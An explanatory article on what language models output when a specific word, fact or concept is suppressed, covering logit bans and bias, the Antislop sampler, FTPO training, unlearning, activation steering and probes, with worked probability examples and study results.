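# What language models do when one specific output is suppressed

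## What suppression does to a model's output, and what counts as a substitute

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It adds each token to the text so far, then uses the longer text to predict the next one. Users of these models, and the companies that build them, often want to stop one particular thing from appearing, such as a word that turns up in every paragraph, a copyrighted passage, or somebody's home address.

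Suppression is any measure meant to make one specific output rarer or impossible. Often the suppressed output goes away and the model produces a substitute, which is an output with the same meaning, fact or effect in another form. Whether a substitute counts as a failure depends on what the person wanted. An editor tired of "crucial" may be happy with "important", but if a company must stop disclosing an address, directions to the house are a failure because they reveal the same location.

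A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Blocking one output may leave the disposition behind it unchanged. Part of the reason is that the probabilities of all possible outputs must sum to one, so any probability removed from one output goes to others.

### From scores to words

At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

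p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that each token's probability depends on every other token's score, because the sum in the softmax denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. When one token loses probability, others gain it.

Decoding is the choice of a token from these probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares them to pieces of a line of length one, where a thrown dart chooses the token. Greedy decoding always takes the largest piece instead. Temperature, a number that divides the logits before they are turned into probabilities, makes the large pieces larger when it is low and evens the pieces out when it is high. Top-k sampling keeps only the k largest pieces. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of pieces whose total passes a threshold, typically 0.90 to 0.95. Both then stretch the remaining pieces to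 fill the line. Ordinary decoding therefore routinely discards tokens and rescales the rest, and a ban does the same with a token chosen by a person.

### What a ban does to the probabilities

To ban a token, software sets its logit to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero. Lee (2025), in *(G)I-DLE*, gives the general formula: divide each permitted token's probability by the total probability of all permitted tokens. For a single banned token that comes to

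p_new(i) = p(i) / (1 − p(banned))

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Trust is ___ to any negotiation", with the probabilities in the left-hand column, and someone bans "crucial".

| Next word | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| crucial | 0.40 | 0 |
| important | 0.25 | 0.417 |
| key | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| central | 0.10 | 0.167 |
| all other words | 0.10 | 0.167 |

The banned word now has a probability of zero. The probability that the model expresses the idea that trust matters a great deal has fallen from 0.90 to 0.83. Under greedy decoding, the ban doesn't make the model any less likely to express this idea, because it always picks "important".

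More generally, if all the ways of expressing an idea have total probability m, and the banned one has probability b, the idea's probability after the ban is (m − b)/(1 − b). The loss is small when m is much closer to 1 than b is, even if b is large. If the banned token has no synonym, m equals b for one-word answers, and their probability drops to zero. Suppose "Paris" has probability 0.90 after "The capital of France is" and no other single word names the city. Banning "Paris" makes every remaining token ten times as likely, including wrong cities. It also makes "the" more likely, which may lead to a longer correct answer, such as "the city with the Eiffel Tower".

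A ban preserves the ratios among the probabilities of the remaining words, so "important" is still five-thirds as likely as "key". Lee also notes that, of all the distributions that obey the ban, the resulting distribution is the closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The ban does not weaken whatever made the model favour the idea in the first place.

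When text is longer than one token, the mixture of substitutes depends on how a word is banned. Imagine a model that begins a phrase with "a" 60% of the time and "an" 40% of the time. After "a" it writes "crucial" two-thirds of the time, and after "an" it always writes "important". If we generate whole phrases and discard those containing "crucial", "an important" makes up two-thirds of what remains. If we instead block "crucial" during generation, "an important" still appears only 40% of the time. The model still begins with "a" 60% of the time, and the block then forces it to use endings it would otherwise have chosen only a third of the time after "a". *AdapTrack* (2025) shows that this distortion arises because the rescaling of probabilities at each step differs from one text to another and does not cancel out. According to *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), correcting it requires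 weighting each candidate token by the probability that a text continuing from it will satisfy the constraint. Tokens that are only parts of words cause further failures.

### Where suppression can act

Suppression can act in five places. A filter checks finished text and discards or edits it. A mask removes tokens during decoding, as in the ban above. The prompt can include an instruction to avoid something. Other methods alter activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers, or change the weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division to survey unlearning, the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

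These places differ in what suppression there can guarantee. A prompt or further training makes an output less likely but still possible. A mask makes it impossible, but as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Decode-Time Grammars*, the guarantee concerns "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers". That was enough when they had models write database queries. In one test where the model could fill in column names freely, all 90 queries named a column that did not exist, and a mask that admitted only the columns in the database made that error impossible. This worked because the right answers formed a short list, whereas a ban on a word forbids a short list of items and leaves the rest of the language open.

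Several methods change the model's activations. One trains a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split activations into recognisable features, then sets the features linked to the unwanted material to a negative value as the model runs. Another, called RMU, retrains a few layers so that the model maps unwanted material to a random point in its activation space.

Training on the weights shows most clearly how substitutes can come about by design. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse and pushes down the probability of the unwanted text. It gives the model no indication of what to write instead, and according to Ren and colleagues the result is often incoherent. Later methods therefore specify a replacement. One minimises

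1 + p(target) − (highest probability among the other tokens)

which lowers the unwanted token and raises its nearest rival at the same time. Another trains the model towards its own distribution with the unwanted token deleted and the rest rescaled, so that the arithmetic of the ban ends up inside the weights. Even without such a design, penalising one answer can push probability towards answers the model already found likely, the so-called squeezing effect.

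### Four outcomes

Once someone has suppressed an output, four things can happen, and a single measure can produce more than one of them.

The unlearning literature defines real removal strictly. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) counts removal as successful if the resulting model is indistinguishable, within a stated tolerance, from one retrained from scratch without the forget set, the examples the model is supposed to lose. A correctly unlearned model should therefore still know a fact from those examples if it also appears elsewhere in the training data. It should also lose any general skill the examples taught that the retrained model lacks, however useful the skill is. This definition fits private records better than verbal habits, since nobody can point to the documents that gave a model its habit of using "crucial". For a habit, removal has to mean something looser: the model no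 longer does the habit's job in any way.

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) distinguish removal methods, which target the influence of data on a model's parameters, from suppression methods, which target information in its outputs. They argue that treating the two as interchangeable causes confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts a level between removal and suppression, where a method has weakened the internal traces of the material without eliminating them.

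In substitution, the model does the same job with different words, and this can begin as soon as the original output is suppressed. Relapse is the return of the suppressed output itself after later training or a change of conditions. Ren and colleagues describe unlearned models that recovered forgotten content after further training on material that did not contain it. They also describe unlearned models that failed on a full question but answered correctly when the prompt contained only part of it.

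The fourth outcome is damage to unrelated output. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a developer wants a model to forget who wrote the book *Watermelon on the Moon* and applies gradient ascent to the sentence "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988". Training lowers the probability of the whole sentence, including "The author of" and "was born in", which the model needs for other purposes.

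It can be hard to remove one feature without damaging another. In *Hidden, not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a very small network that represents sixteen features in four internal dimensions, with two of the features, A and B, at opposite ends of the same axis. Deleting B's direction from the internal representation raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. Training only the output stage to suppress B did not change A's error. A network this small proves little about large models by itself, but it shows a case where deleting a feature harms another and hiding it does not. In such a case, training that penalises errors on everything else will favour hiding.

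### Judging whether two outputs are equivalent

Calling one output a substitute for another requires judging that the two do the same job. The easiest measure to compute is word overlap, which scores such as ROUGE calculate by counting the words or word sequences that a text shares with a reference. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) give three answers to a question about the capital of France: "The capital of France is Paris", "The capital of France is Madrid" and "It's Paris". The first two share five of their six words but contradict each other, while the third shares only the word "Paris" with the first but states the same fact.

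This error makes suppression look more successful than it is, because a measure that counts shared words treats any rewording as success. It also favors evasion. Yoon and colleagues observe that a model that refuses everything scores near zero, while a model that had never seen the data would score higher because some of its guesses would be partly correct.

Embedding similarity is meant to compare the meaning of two texts rather than their wording. A network converts each text into a long list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between the two lists measures how close the texts are. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) found little word overlap between models' answers and the reference answers, yet cosine similarity above 99% for every model. The models may have paraphrased very well, but it is at least as likely that the measure doesn't distinguish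 good answers from bad ones. A second semantic measure put the same answers at 51 to 53%. Tests by Hoche and colleagues, with 1,000 pairs of answers in each, give some support to the second explanation. When they rewrote correct answers so that only the key fact changed, the contradictory pairs still averaged 0.91. Similarity computed from a language model's own internal states did little better, at 0.87 for pairs such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital".

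A stricter test is mutual entailment. *Propaganda AI* (2025) counts two responses as equivalent if and only if each entails the other, and uses GPT-4o-mini to judge each direction, given the original question. This test can be too strict. "Crucial" entails "important" but not the reverse, so the most obvious substitute in the worked example fails. Off-the-shelf entailment models are stricter still. Hoche and colleagues report an average score of 0.29 for correct answers that differed mainly in length, and 0.27 when they compared a full sentence with the bare name "Paris". They got better results by training an encoder on questions and answers together, so that it compared only the fact at issue.

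The remaining option is to give a human or model judge the question and a stated criterion. Human judges are slow and expensive, and model judges make their own errors, but the criterion is more contentious than the choice of judge. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a system told to forget that Paris is the capital of France must also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. No metric can settle this, so whoever orders the suppression has to specify how far it extends, and that determines how many outputs count as substitutes.

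### The packed glass

Philosophers distinguish between hiding a tendency and getting rid of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Dispositions* (2006) gives the example of a fragile glass in packing material. The glass does not break when struck, but most of us would still call it fragile, because the packing blocks the process that leads from the blow to the breakage without changing the glass. The packing is called a masker, and its effect on the disposition is called masking. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) describes a change to the glass itself. Glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile, so nobody has to guard it afterwards.

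The encyclopedia also describes finks, devices that change an object's disposition at the moment it is tested. One makes a live wire go dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. One unlearning method in the survey by Ren and colleagues is close to a fink. A detector compares each prompt with the forgotten material and, when the two are similar, loads a small set of extra weights that suppresses the answer. The original model handles all other prompts.

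Choi and Gundersen reject the standard account of the glass. They hold that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, but not disposed to break when struck. Their opponents reply that an exact duplicate of the glass, standing unpacked on a table, is clearly disposed to break, and that a thing's dispositions should not depend on its surroundings. For an engineer, the disagreement is mostly about wording, since both sides agree on what happens when the packing comes off. Still, it shows why it is useful to state the conditions whenever one says that a model is, or is no longer, disposed to do something.

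A related but more important dispute is whether something inside an object can mask its dispositions. This matters when suppression changes a model's weights, because the block is then part of the model. Choi argues that an object is not fragile if an internal feature would always prevent it from breaking. Ashwell (2010) argues in *Superficial dispositionalism* that anyone who believes in masks should accept internal ones as well. On Choi's view, a model whose own weights reliably block an output has lost the disposition to produce it. On Ashwell's view, the model may still have the disposition, with a mask that keeps it from showing. The practical difference is whether the model can lose the block and keep what it was blocking.

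Substitution also relies on an idea many philosophers accept, that a single disposition can show itself in several ways. A fragile object, for example, may shatter, crack or splinter. Taping a window holds the pieces together if it breaks but does not strengthen the glass. Similarly, a model's tendency to stress importance can produce "crucial", "important" or "key", and blocking one of these words does not by itself show whether the tendency has changed.

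### What evidence would separate masking from removal

Filters, masks, instructions and edits to activations made while the model runs do not change the weights, so removing them restores the original model. Only training that alters the weights leaves it uncertain whether the model can still produce the suppressed output.

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes inferring a model's dispositions from its behaviour across many prompts, contexts and disturbances, much as psychologists infer anxiety from many answers. But different dispositions can produce the same outputs under a sample of conditions, as *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) observes. Useful tests therefore use conditions that the suppression training did not cover, such as reworded questions, other languages, further training on harmless material, or quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. Any model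 can learn a fact if someone teaches it, so recovery of a suppressed fact is evidence of masking only when a model that never had the data fails to recover it in the same way. To detect substitution, the tester has to count how often the model's outputs serve the same function, in any wording, before and after suppression.

Researchers can also look for suppressed information in a model's internal activations. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves softmax probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to prove that a model can hold a great deal of information without any of it affecting the output, if the information is stored along a direction in the last internal state that raises all logits equally. The theorem shows only that this is possible, so the team tested whether it happens by training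 probes, here small decoders that generate text from the activations of a single layer, on part of the forget set and testing them on the rest. One test question was the year in which Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. After one unlearning method the model answered 2004, but the probe three layers below the output still produced 2005. Two other methods gave the same pattern. A year is easy to guess nearly right, so a single example is weak evidence, but the team found substantial leakage across three benchmarks. They also found leakage in RMU, which had appeared to remove the information when tested with simpler probes that only had to classify.

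A probe's failure to find something is weaker evidence than a success. In the small network of Samanta and colleagues, restoring a single number, the bias on B's output, raised the detection of B from chance level (0.505, where 1 is perfect) to 0.815. Another patch also made B's output larger, but the output responded most strongly when B was absent and scored 0.159, so a larger output alone doesn't show recovery. When training could also change the internal representation, restoring the bias didn't help and a simple probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511. This looks very much like removal, but more flexible predictors could still detect traces of B.

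## Word blacklists applied while text is generated

A blacklist applied during generation doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only hide a habit. What the model produces instead varies in quality. The most common tool is a setting called logit bias. A developer supplies a list of tokens with a number for each, and the software adds each number to that token's score, or logit, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100 on models that support the setting.

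Adding b to a logit multiplies the token's odds, its probability divided by that of all other tokens together, by e^b. A token with probability p therefore ends up with

p_new = p·e^b / (1 − p + p·e^b)

A bias of −1 cuts a token's odds to about 37% of their old value, −8 divides them by about 3,000, and −100 in practice bans it. In OpenAI's example, a model that cannot easily write "pot" after "To make soup, you'll need a" may write "saucepan" instead, which means nearly the same thing. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page gave an example in which "time" was banned after "Once upon a", and the model continued with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", the opening of Poe's "The Raven". This ban changed the whole text because few other words fit after "Once upon a".

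### One word, several tokens

Logit bias applies to tokens, and the same word can appear as several tokens. Most vocabularies store a preceding space as part of the token, so "car", " car" and "Car" can be three separate tokens, and banning one leaves the other two available. A token can also be a fragment of other words, so a penalty on "car" can make "cartoon" and "scar" rarer too.

Latitude, the company that makes the text adventure game AI Dungeon, wrote *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* about six months after testers first got access to GPT-3. The article describes asking the model for the capital of France. GPT-3 gave " Paris" a probability of 41%. A bias of −1 lowered this to 20%, but " Paris" was still the most likely token. With a bias of −10, the model answered "paris" in lower case, built from the tokens " par" and "is". When Latitude penalised " par" as well, the model replied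 "France is a country", which did not answer the question.

Latitude built a feature called Banned Words on this mechanism. For each word a player listed, the software searched GPT-3's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for every single-token version of the word, ignoring capitals, and gave each a bias of −100. "Suddenly" had three such versions. If a word took several tokens, the software also penalised the first one, which could block unrelated words with the same beginning. Some players banned "suddenly" because it tended to appear when their character was about to die, but the model could still write the death without that word.

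The company later withdrew the feature. AI Dungeon's *What happened to Banned Words?* explains that most players did not understand tokens and grew frustrated when subjects they thought they had banned kept appearing. Newer models also no longer supported logit bias, so the list had no effect on them. AI Dungeon now recommends written instructions instead. Players had used the feature to avoid clichés and to exclude subjects such as witchcraft, sexual content, or modern technology in historical stories. Even a complete list of tokens would have worked well only for clichés, because a story can describe a witch's spell without using any of the obvious words.

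Some later masks are more thorough. One in *Don't Say It!* (2026) also blocks the inflected and derived forms of a forbidden word, but it sometimes blocks a harmless word with the same root.

### A trial with eight articles

The software developer Schmalbach describes a small trial from July 2026 in *I Tried to Make AI Writing Sound Human by Banning AI Words*. The model DeepSeek V4 Flash edited eight AI-generated articles twice each, with instructions to preserve every fact and qualification. One edit was a control, and the other applied a bias of −8 to words that appear unusually often in AI writing. The original articles contained 264 of these words and the biased edits contained 180, a drop of about a third. Schmalbach gives no count for the control edits, so ordinary editing may account for part of the drop.

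Seven of the eight biased edits preserved the meaning. The eighth changed the name of something in the article and dropped the word "appears", which turned a cautious observation into a flat assertion. Another biased edit read worse than its source because it changed "That detail matters because" to "That details why". After Schmalbach rejected every article with a changed meaning or worse prose, seven control edits and six biased edits remained. This was one developer's trial of one model, and a difference of one article could easily be due to chance.

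The output still contained 180 watched words after a penalty that divides their odds by 3,000, probably partly because an editing model mostly copies. If the model gives the next word of the source a probability of 0.9999, a bias of −8 lowers that only to 0.77. A bias of −12 would lower it to 0.06, so it should remove far more words. In another set of tests, however, going from −4 to −12 did not consistently do so, so copying can't be the whole explanation. At −100 every watched word disappeared, but the model then repeated the same text until it reached the output limit.

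Schmalbach also put a 93-word list in the prompt of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not accept logit bias. Watched words fell from eleven across five control articles to one across five written with the list, but two of those five lost or changed information. Nine OpenAI models Schmalbach tried rejected the logit bias setting, and one provider of another model accepted a ban of −100 but ignored it.

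*Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) found the same kinds of damage under a much harsher restriction, which blocked the model's first choice at the start of nearly every word. The chat version of Google's Gemma 3 12B still solved 90% of the school mathematics problems it had solved without the block. For the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was only 16%, and many of its failures were loops in which a short fragment repeated until the output reached its length limit. The models failed almost every time they had to write Python code, because keywords such as "def" and "return" have no synonyms.

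Kamijo and colleagues also found that Gemma scored 0.81 on the mathematics problems with blocking at the start of words, but 0.01 with blocking in the middle of them. Any blacklist that penalises fragments could cause a similar drop, because a model that has already written half a word has few sensible ways to finish it.

### Going back to the start of a phrase

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, avoid the fragment problem by waiting until the whole banned phrase has appeared. They call overused phrases "slop" and find them by dividing a phrase's frequency in a model's fiction by its frequency in human writing. For the name "Elara" in stories by Gemma 3 12B, the ratio is 85,513. If "catatonic" consists of the tokens "cat" and "atonic", an ordinary ban on its first token also blocks other words that begin with "cat". The Antislop sampler works differently:

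1. Generate a token, and keep a record of the probabilities at each position.
2. Check whether the text now contains a banned word, phrase or pattern.
3. If it does, go back to the phrase's first token and multiply that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1.
4. Discard every candidate whose probability is below a set fraction of the top candidate's, then draw again and continue.
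5. If the same token comes up again, let the phrase stand, so that the process does not loop.

Steps 4 and 5 make a soft ban possible. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list with s = 0.2, and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "Mural" 0.0005. The penalty divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099. "Mural" is now about a twentieth as likely as "Tapestry", so if the sampler discards words less than a tenth as likely as the top one, it discards "Mural" and writes "Tapestry". With s = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt required them. Setting s to 1 is effectively a hard ban.

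The sampler can also ban sentence patterns. With a set of search expressions for "It's not X, it's Y", it eliminated that construction from the output of Qwen3 4B, a small model. The main drawback is slower generation, because the sampler discards some generated text each time it returns to an earlier position. Output per second fell by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

### Training the ban into the weights

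To avoid that drawback, Paech and colleagues use the sampler's corrections as training data. Their method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), changes the model's weights so that it can generate text without the blacklist. Each training example contains the text before a banned phrase, the rejected token that began the phrase, and several acceptable alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, the rejected token is "Elara" and the alternatives are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". FTPO thus deliberately trains the model to use substitutes and spreads the probability over several of them.

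The quantity that training minimises has three parts:

L = L_pref + λ₁·L_target + λ₂·L_other

For each alternative, the first part is log(1 + e^(m − Δ)), where Δ is the alternative's logit minus the rejected token's logit and m is the target for Δ. A weight on this term shrinks to zero as Δ reaches m, so the term stops widening the gap once it reaches the target. The second part penalises the rejected token and the alternatives if their logits move more than a small distance from their original values. The third penalises any change in the logits of the rest of the vocabulary.

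In one run, the rejected tokens' logits fell by 3.93 on average and the alternatives' rose by 1.23, which raised the odds of an alternative over the rejected token about 170-fold. The model collapsed into repeating single words when the limit on the alternatives' lead over the rejected token was effectively switched off.

They compared FTPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains a model to favour one answer over another. Both methods used the same examples, but DPO could make only one alternative more likely at a time. The table gives results for Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5 graded writing quality, mainly for errors, coherence and repetition. The diversity score measures how varied the vocabulary is, with the original model set at 100.

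| Method | Banned patterns | Reduction in their use | Writing quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

The sampler removed every banned pattern, even with 8,000 on the list, and the writing it produced scored slightly above the original model's. Ordinary token banning was already unusable at 2,000 patterns, and at 8,000 its quality score fell to 28. The 90% reduction reported for FTPO applies to the shorter lists on Gemma. On Llama 3.3 70B, which this kind of training damages more easily, the researchers had to restrict training to the output layer, and the reduction was 66%.

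### What came in place of the banned names

None of these measures shows what replaced the banned phrases. The suppression rate counts only patterns on the list, and the diversity score would barely change if a model replaced "Elara" with "Hemlock" in every story. The researchers did expect the model to overuse some of the replacements. They explain in comments in their configuration file that further rounds of banning catch slop that emerges after the first.

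*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measures what replaces one kind of slop, overused character names. Its main statistic is the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name. The paper splits this probability into a part due to names the model already overused and a part due to all other names, so that a newly overused name shows up even if nobody listed it.

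One of the models Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested was a version of Gemma 3 27B trained with FTPO. Training roughly halved the probability of a shared name, from 0.091 to 0.044. "Elara", which the original model used 42 times in about 200 stories, dropped out of the top three names, and "Flora" entered with 15 uses. "Tiber" remained the most common name, though its uses fell from 68 to 47. The researchers conclude that new favourites grow as the banned names disappear, but these counts only modestly support that. Training also halved the concentration of stock sentence openings in English and left the dominant Spanish one unchanged.

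Their evidence on blacklists is stronger, although they put the list in the prompt instead of blocking tokens. They told each model to avoid its own 20 most frequent names. Averaged over 19 models, the part of the statistic due to familiar names fell from 0.070 to 0.002, while the part due to other names rose from 0.002 to 0.014. Gemma replaced "Tiber" with "Hemlock", which it used 44 times, and Ministral went from using "Elias" 30 times to using "Veyra" 42 times. The researchers call this the balloon effect and conclude that lists displace slop without removing it, but that is too strong, since the total fell by more than three-quarters. The replacement names were also stranger, as the share of characters in English stories with a first name found in official registers fell from 52% to 20%.

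Repetition nearly vanished when a running count of names replaced the fixed list. The model wrote each story with placeholders and then proposed five sets of names, and the software rejected any set containing a name that was already too common, whether old or new. The probability of a shared name fell from 0.073 to 0.004. Most of that drop came from asking for several sets of names, which alone lowered the probability to 0.008. The count then kept new names from becoming too common.

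### Masking a word and planning around it

Someone who knows in advance that a word is forbidden can choose a sentence that doesn't need it. A mask acts only when the word is about to appear, and by then the earlier part of the sentence is fixed. Suppose a model starts a sentence about trust with "Trust plays a" 70% of the time and "Trust matters" 30% of the time. After "plays a", it continues with "crucial role" 90% of the time and "minor role" 10% of the time. The table shows the effect of forbidding "crucial".

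| Sentence | No ban | Masked at the word | Planned from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust plays a crucial role | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust plays a minor role | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Trust matters | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The last column shows how often the model would write each sentence among the cases where it avoids "crucial" without the mask. The mask gives different figures because it doesn't lower the probability of "plays a", which leads to a permitted sentence only one time in ten. In this example, the model calls trust unimportant 70% of the time with the mask, ten times as often as without it, although the mask blocks only one word.

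The Antislop sampler has a milder form of the same limitation. It goes back to the first word of a banned phrase, so it can replace more text when the phrase is long, but it keeps everything before that point. If the banned phrase is a single word such as "crucial", it would still have to continue from "Trust plays a". FTPO has the same problem because each of its training examples adjusts the choice at the point where the phrase would begin, with the earlier text already in place.

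The simplest exact method is to generate complete texts and discard those that break the rule. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that this gives the right distribution but becomes impractical when few texts pass. If 95% of a model's stories contain something on the list, each acceptable story takes 20 attempts on average, and with thousands of banned phrases almost no story would pass.

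Their alternative develops many partial drafts in parallel and keeps more copies of those that seem likely to reach a valid ending. They estimate that likelihood with a much simpler statistical model trained to imitate the language model. They tested the method on function calls, sentences with required keywords and database queries, but not on word bans. It came close to the right distribution with far fewer drafts than masking-based versions needed.

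FTPO trains the ban into the model's weights. Masks, the Antislop sampler and draft selection work outside the model, so it has no information about the ban when it computes its probabilities. An instruction in the prompt is part of the model's input, so it can affect the wording well before the forbidden word would come up.

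## Telling a model not to mention a word or an idea

Developers often use the prompt to ban a word or idea, as OpenAI did with goblins. In the party game Taboo, one player tries to get another to guess a target word without saying the forbidden words on a card, which tend to be the most obvious clues. The game is a useful test of such bans because players need good substitutes to win.

*Don't Say It!* had language models play with 194 cards from an Italian edition of the game, and it tested three ways of enforcing the rule against using forbidden words. The first was a prompt that listed the words and also ruled out others with the same root. The second was a decoding mask that blocked the words, either from the start or whenever the model completed one. The third was steering, which changed the model's activations as it wrote. The prompt for steering did not mention the forbidden words.

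To test whether the descriptions still worked, the researchers gave each one to a judge model that had not seen the card. They counted a description as successful if the target's first token was among the ten tokens the judge rated most likely. The table shows the results for descriptions by Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The judges were Gemma itself and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

| Method | Kept the rule | Used an exact forbidden word | Target in Gemma's top ten | Target in gpt-oss's top ten |
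|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | 52.1% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Prompt | 91.2% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Mask from the start | 98.5% | 0% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Mask on completed words | 96.4% | 0% | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Steering | 55.7% | 31.4% | 21.1% | 5.7% |

The prompt worked well as a ban, but it more than halved the share of descriptions from which either judge could recover the target. The researchers suggest that a model following an instruction becomes cautious and leaves out information, while a mask pushes it towards less obvious but more precise paraphrases. Human guesses gave some support to this explanation. People found the target in 24 of 63 guesses for masked descriptions (38%), 9 of 29 for steered ones (31%) and 15 of 64 for prompted ones (23%). With so few guesses, the ranking could easily change with more data.

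None of the methods produced very good substitutes. People guessed the target from 85 to 95% of the descriptions that other people wrote or spoke. With a mask, Gemma described semolina as a small drop of liquid, often salty, like a tear.

Masking also led to more use of the target word itself as a substitute, which defeats the purpose of the game, though the prompt did not forbid it. When gpt-oss-20b could reason before answering, it used the target in 4.1% of unrestricted descriptions, but in 7.7% and 12.4% with the two masks. Reasoning helped it follow the ban when the ban was given in the prompt. It complied on 97.4% of cards with reasoning and 72.2% without, which fits the idea that a model can avoid a word more easily when it can plan around it.

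### Steering away from a concept

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to make a concept more or less prominent. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) found that directions trained to bring a concept into the text could also suppress it, without further training, when their sign was reversed.

In the Taboo study, the researchers took their directions from the features of a sparse autoencoder. For each forbidden word, they ran Gemma on the Italian for "The forbidden word is" followed by the word, and chose the feature that responded most strongly to it. They then averaged the directions of all the chosen features to get a single direction d, and changed the activation h at layer 29 of 34 as follows:

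h′ = h + α‖h‖d

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and a negative α moves the activation away from the forbidden concepts.

Steering left an exact forbidden word in almost a third of the descriptions, but Gemma recovered the target more often from steered descriptions than from masked ones. The researchers infer that steering removes the forbidden words but preserves the conceptual associations that make a description informative.

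A simpler explanation is that the descriptions were informative because they contained forbidden words. The card forbids these words because they are good clues, and the unrestricted descriptions, which contained the most forbidden words, were also the easiest to guess. Comparing only descriptions that followed the rule would help separate the two explanations, but the published scores combine them with those that broke it. Steering's advantage over masks is also small, at seven or eight cards out of 194, and gpt-oss ranked steering below both masks. Even if the associations did survive, the steering would have failed, since it was meant to weaken the concepts as well as the words. Averaging may partly explain this, because on a card with five forbidden words each feature supplies only a fifth of the direction.

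Steering also had the side effect of changing the language of some descriptions. Of the steered descriptions in the human test, 45% drifted from Italian into another language, usually English, French or Spanish, compared with 6% of the masked ones. Prompted descriptions stayed in Italian.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a mechanism that could contribute to this. Let a(v) be the amount a concept adds to the logit of token v. Subtracting the concept with strength s changes that logit by −s·a(v), which makes the token less likely if a(v) is positive and more likely if it is negative. Suppose the concept "bear" adds 3 to the logit of "fur" and −2 to that of "invoice". Subtracting it with s = 1 lowers the logit of "fur" by 3 and raises that of "invoice" by 2, which multiplies the odds of "invoice" by about seven. The remedy is to subtract only the positive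 contributions, which still lowers the logit of "fur" but leaves that of "invoice" unchanged. The Taboo researchers changed activations deeper in the network, so this fix would not apply directly to their method. But if their features also represented Italian in general, steering away from them would favour other languages.

### Whether a banned concept remains inside the model

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, examined a model's activations to see whether banning a concept weakens it there or only stops the model from mentioning it. They built 136 writing tasks, such as "Describe an arctic environment", across 17 concept categories, including white bears, weapons, self-harm, religion and fraud. Each task came in five versions: one had no added instruction, and the others asked for the concept, banned it by name, banned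 a description of it, or banned something unrelated.

For each concept, Ramnauth and Scassellati trained a probe, a simple classifier, at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish sentences about the concept from similar sentences without it. They then applied the probes to the writing tasks, where a score near 1 means the activations look as if the concept is present. At layer 4, on tokens associated with the concept, the average score was 0.07 with no instruction, 0.88 with a ban and 0.87 with a request to include the concept. They conclude that a ban can suppress a concept's expression while much of its internal representation remains.

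But "Do not mention white bear" puts the words "white bear" into the model's input, and the probe may just be detecting them there. The scores at layer 0 make this likely, because this layer represents each token separately, before the model has combined "white bear" with "do not". The probe already scored 0.802 there for both the ban and the request, compared with 0.219 for no instruction. The score under a ban changed only modestly in later layers.

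When Ramnauth and Scassellati read only the last token, the score at layer 3 was 0.67 for the ban and 0.37 for the request. Their example prompts suggest that the ban scored higher because of where the concept's name appears, rather than because forbidding a concept makes it more prominent than asking for it. The ban ends with "white bear", while the request continues with "in the description", so the last token is much closer to the name in the ban.

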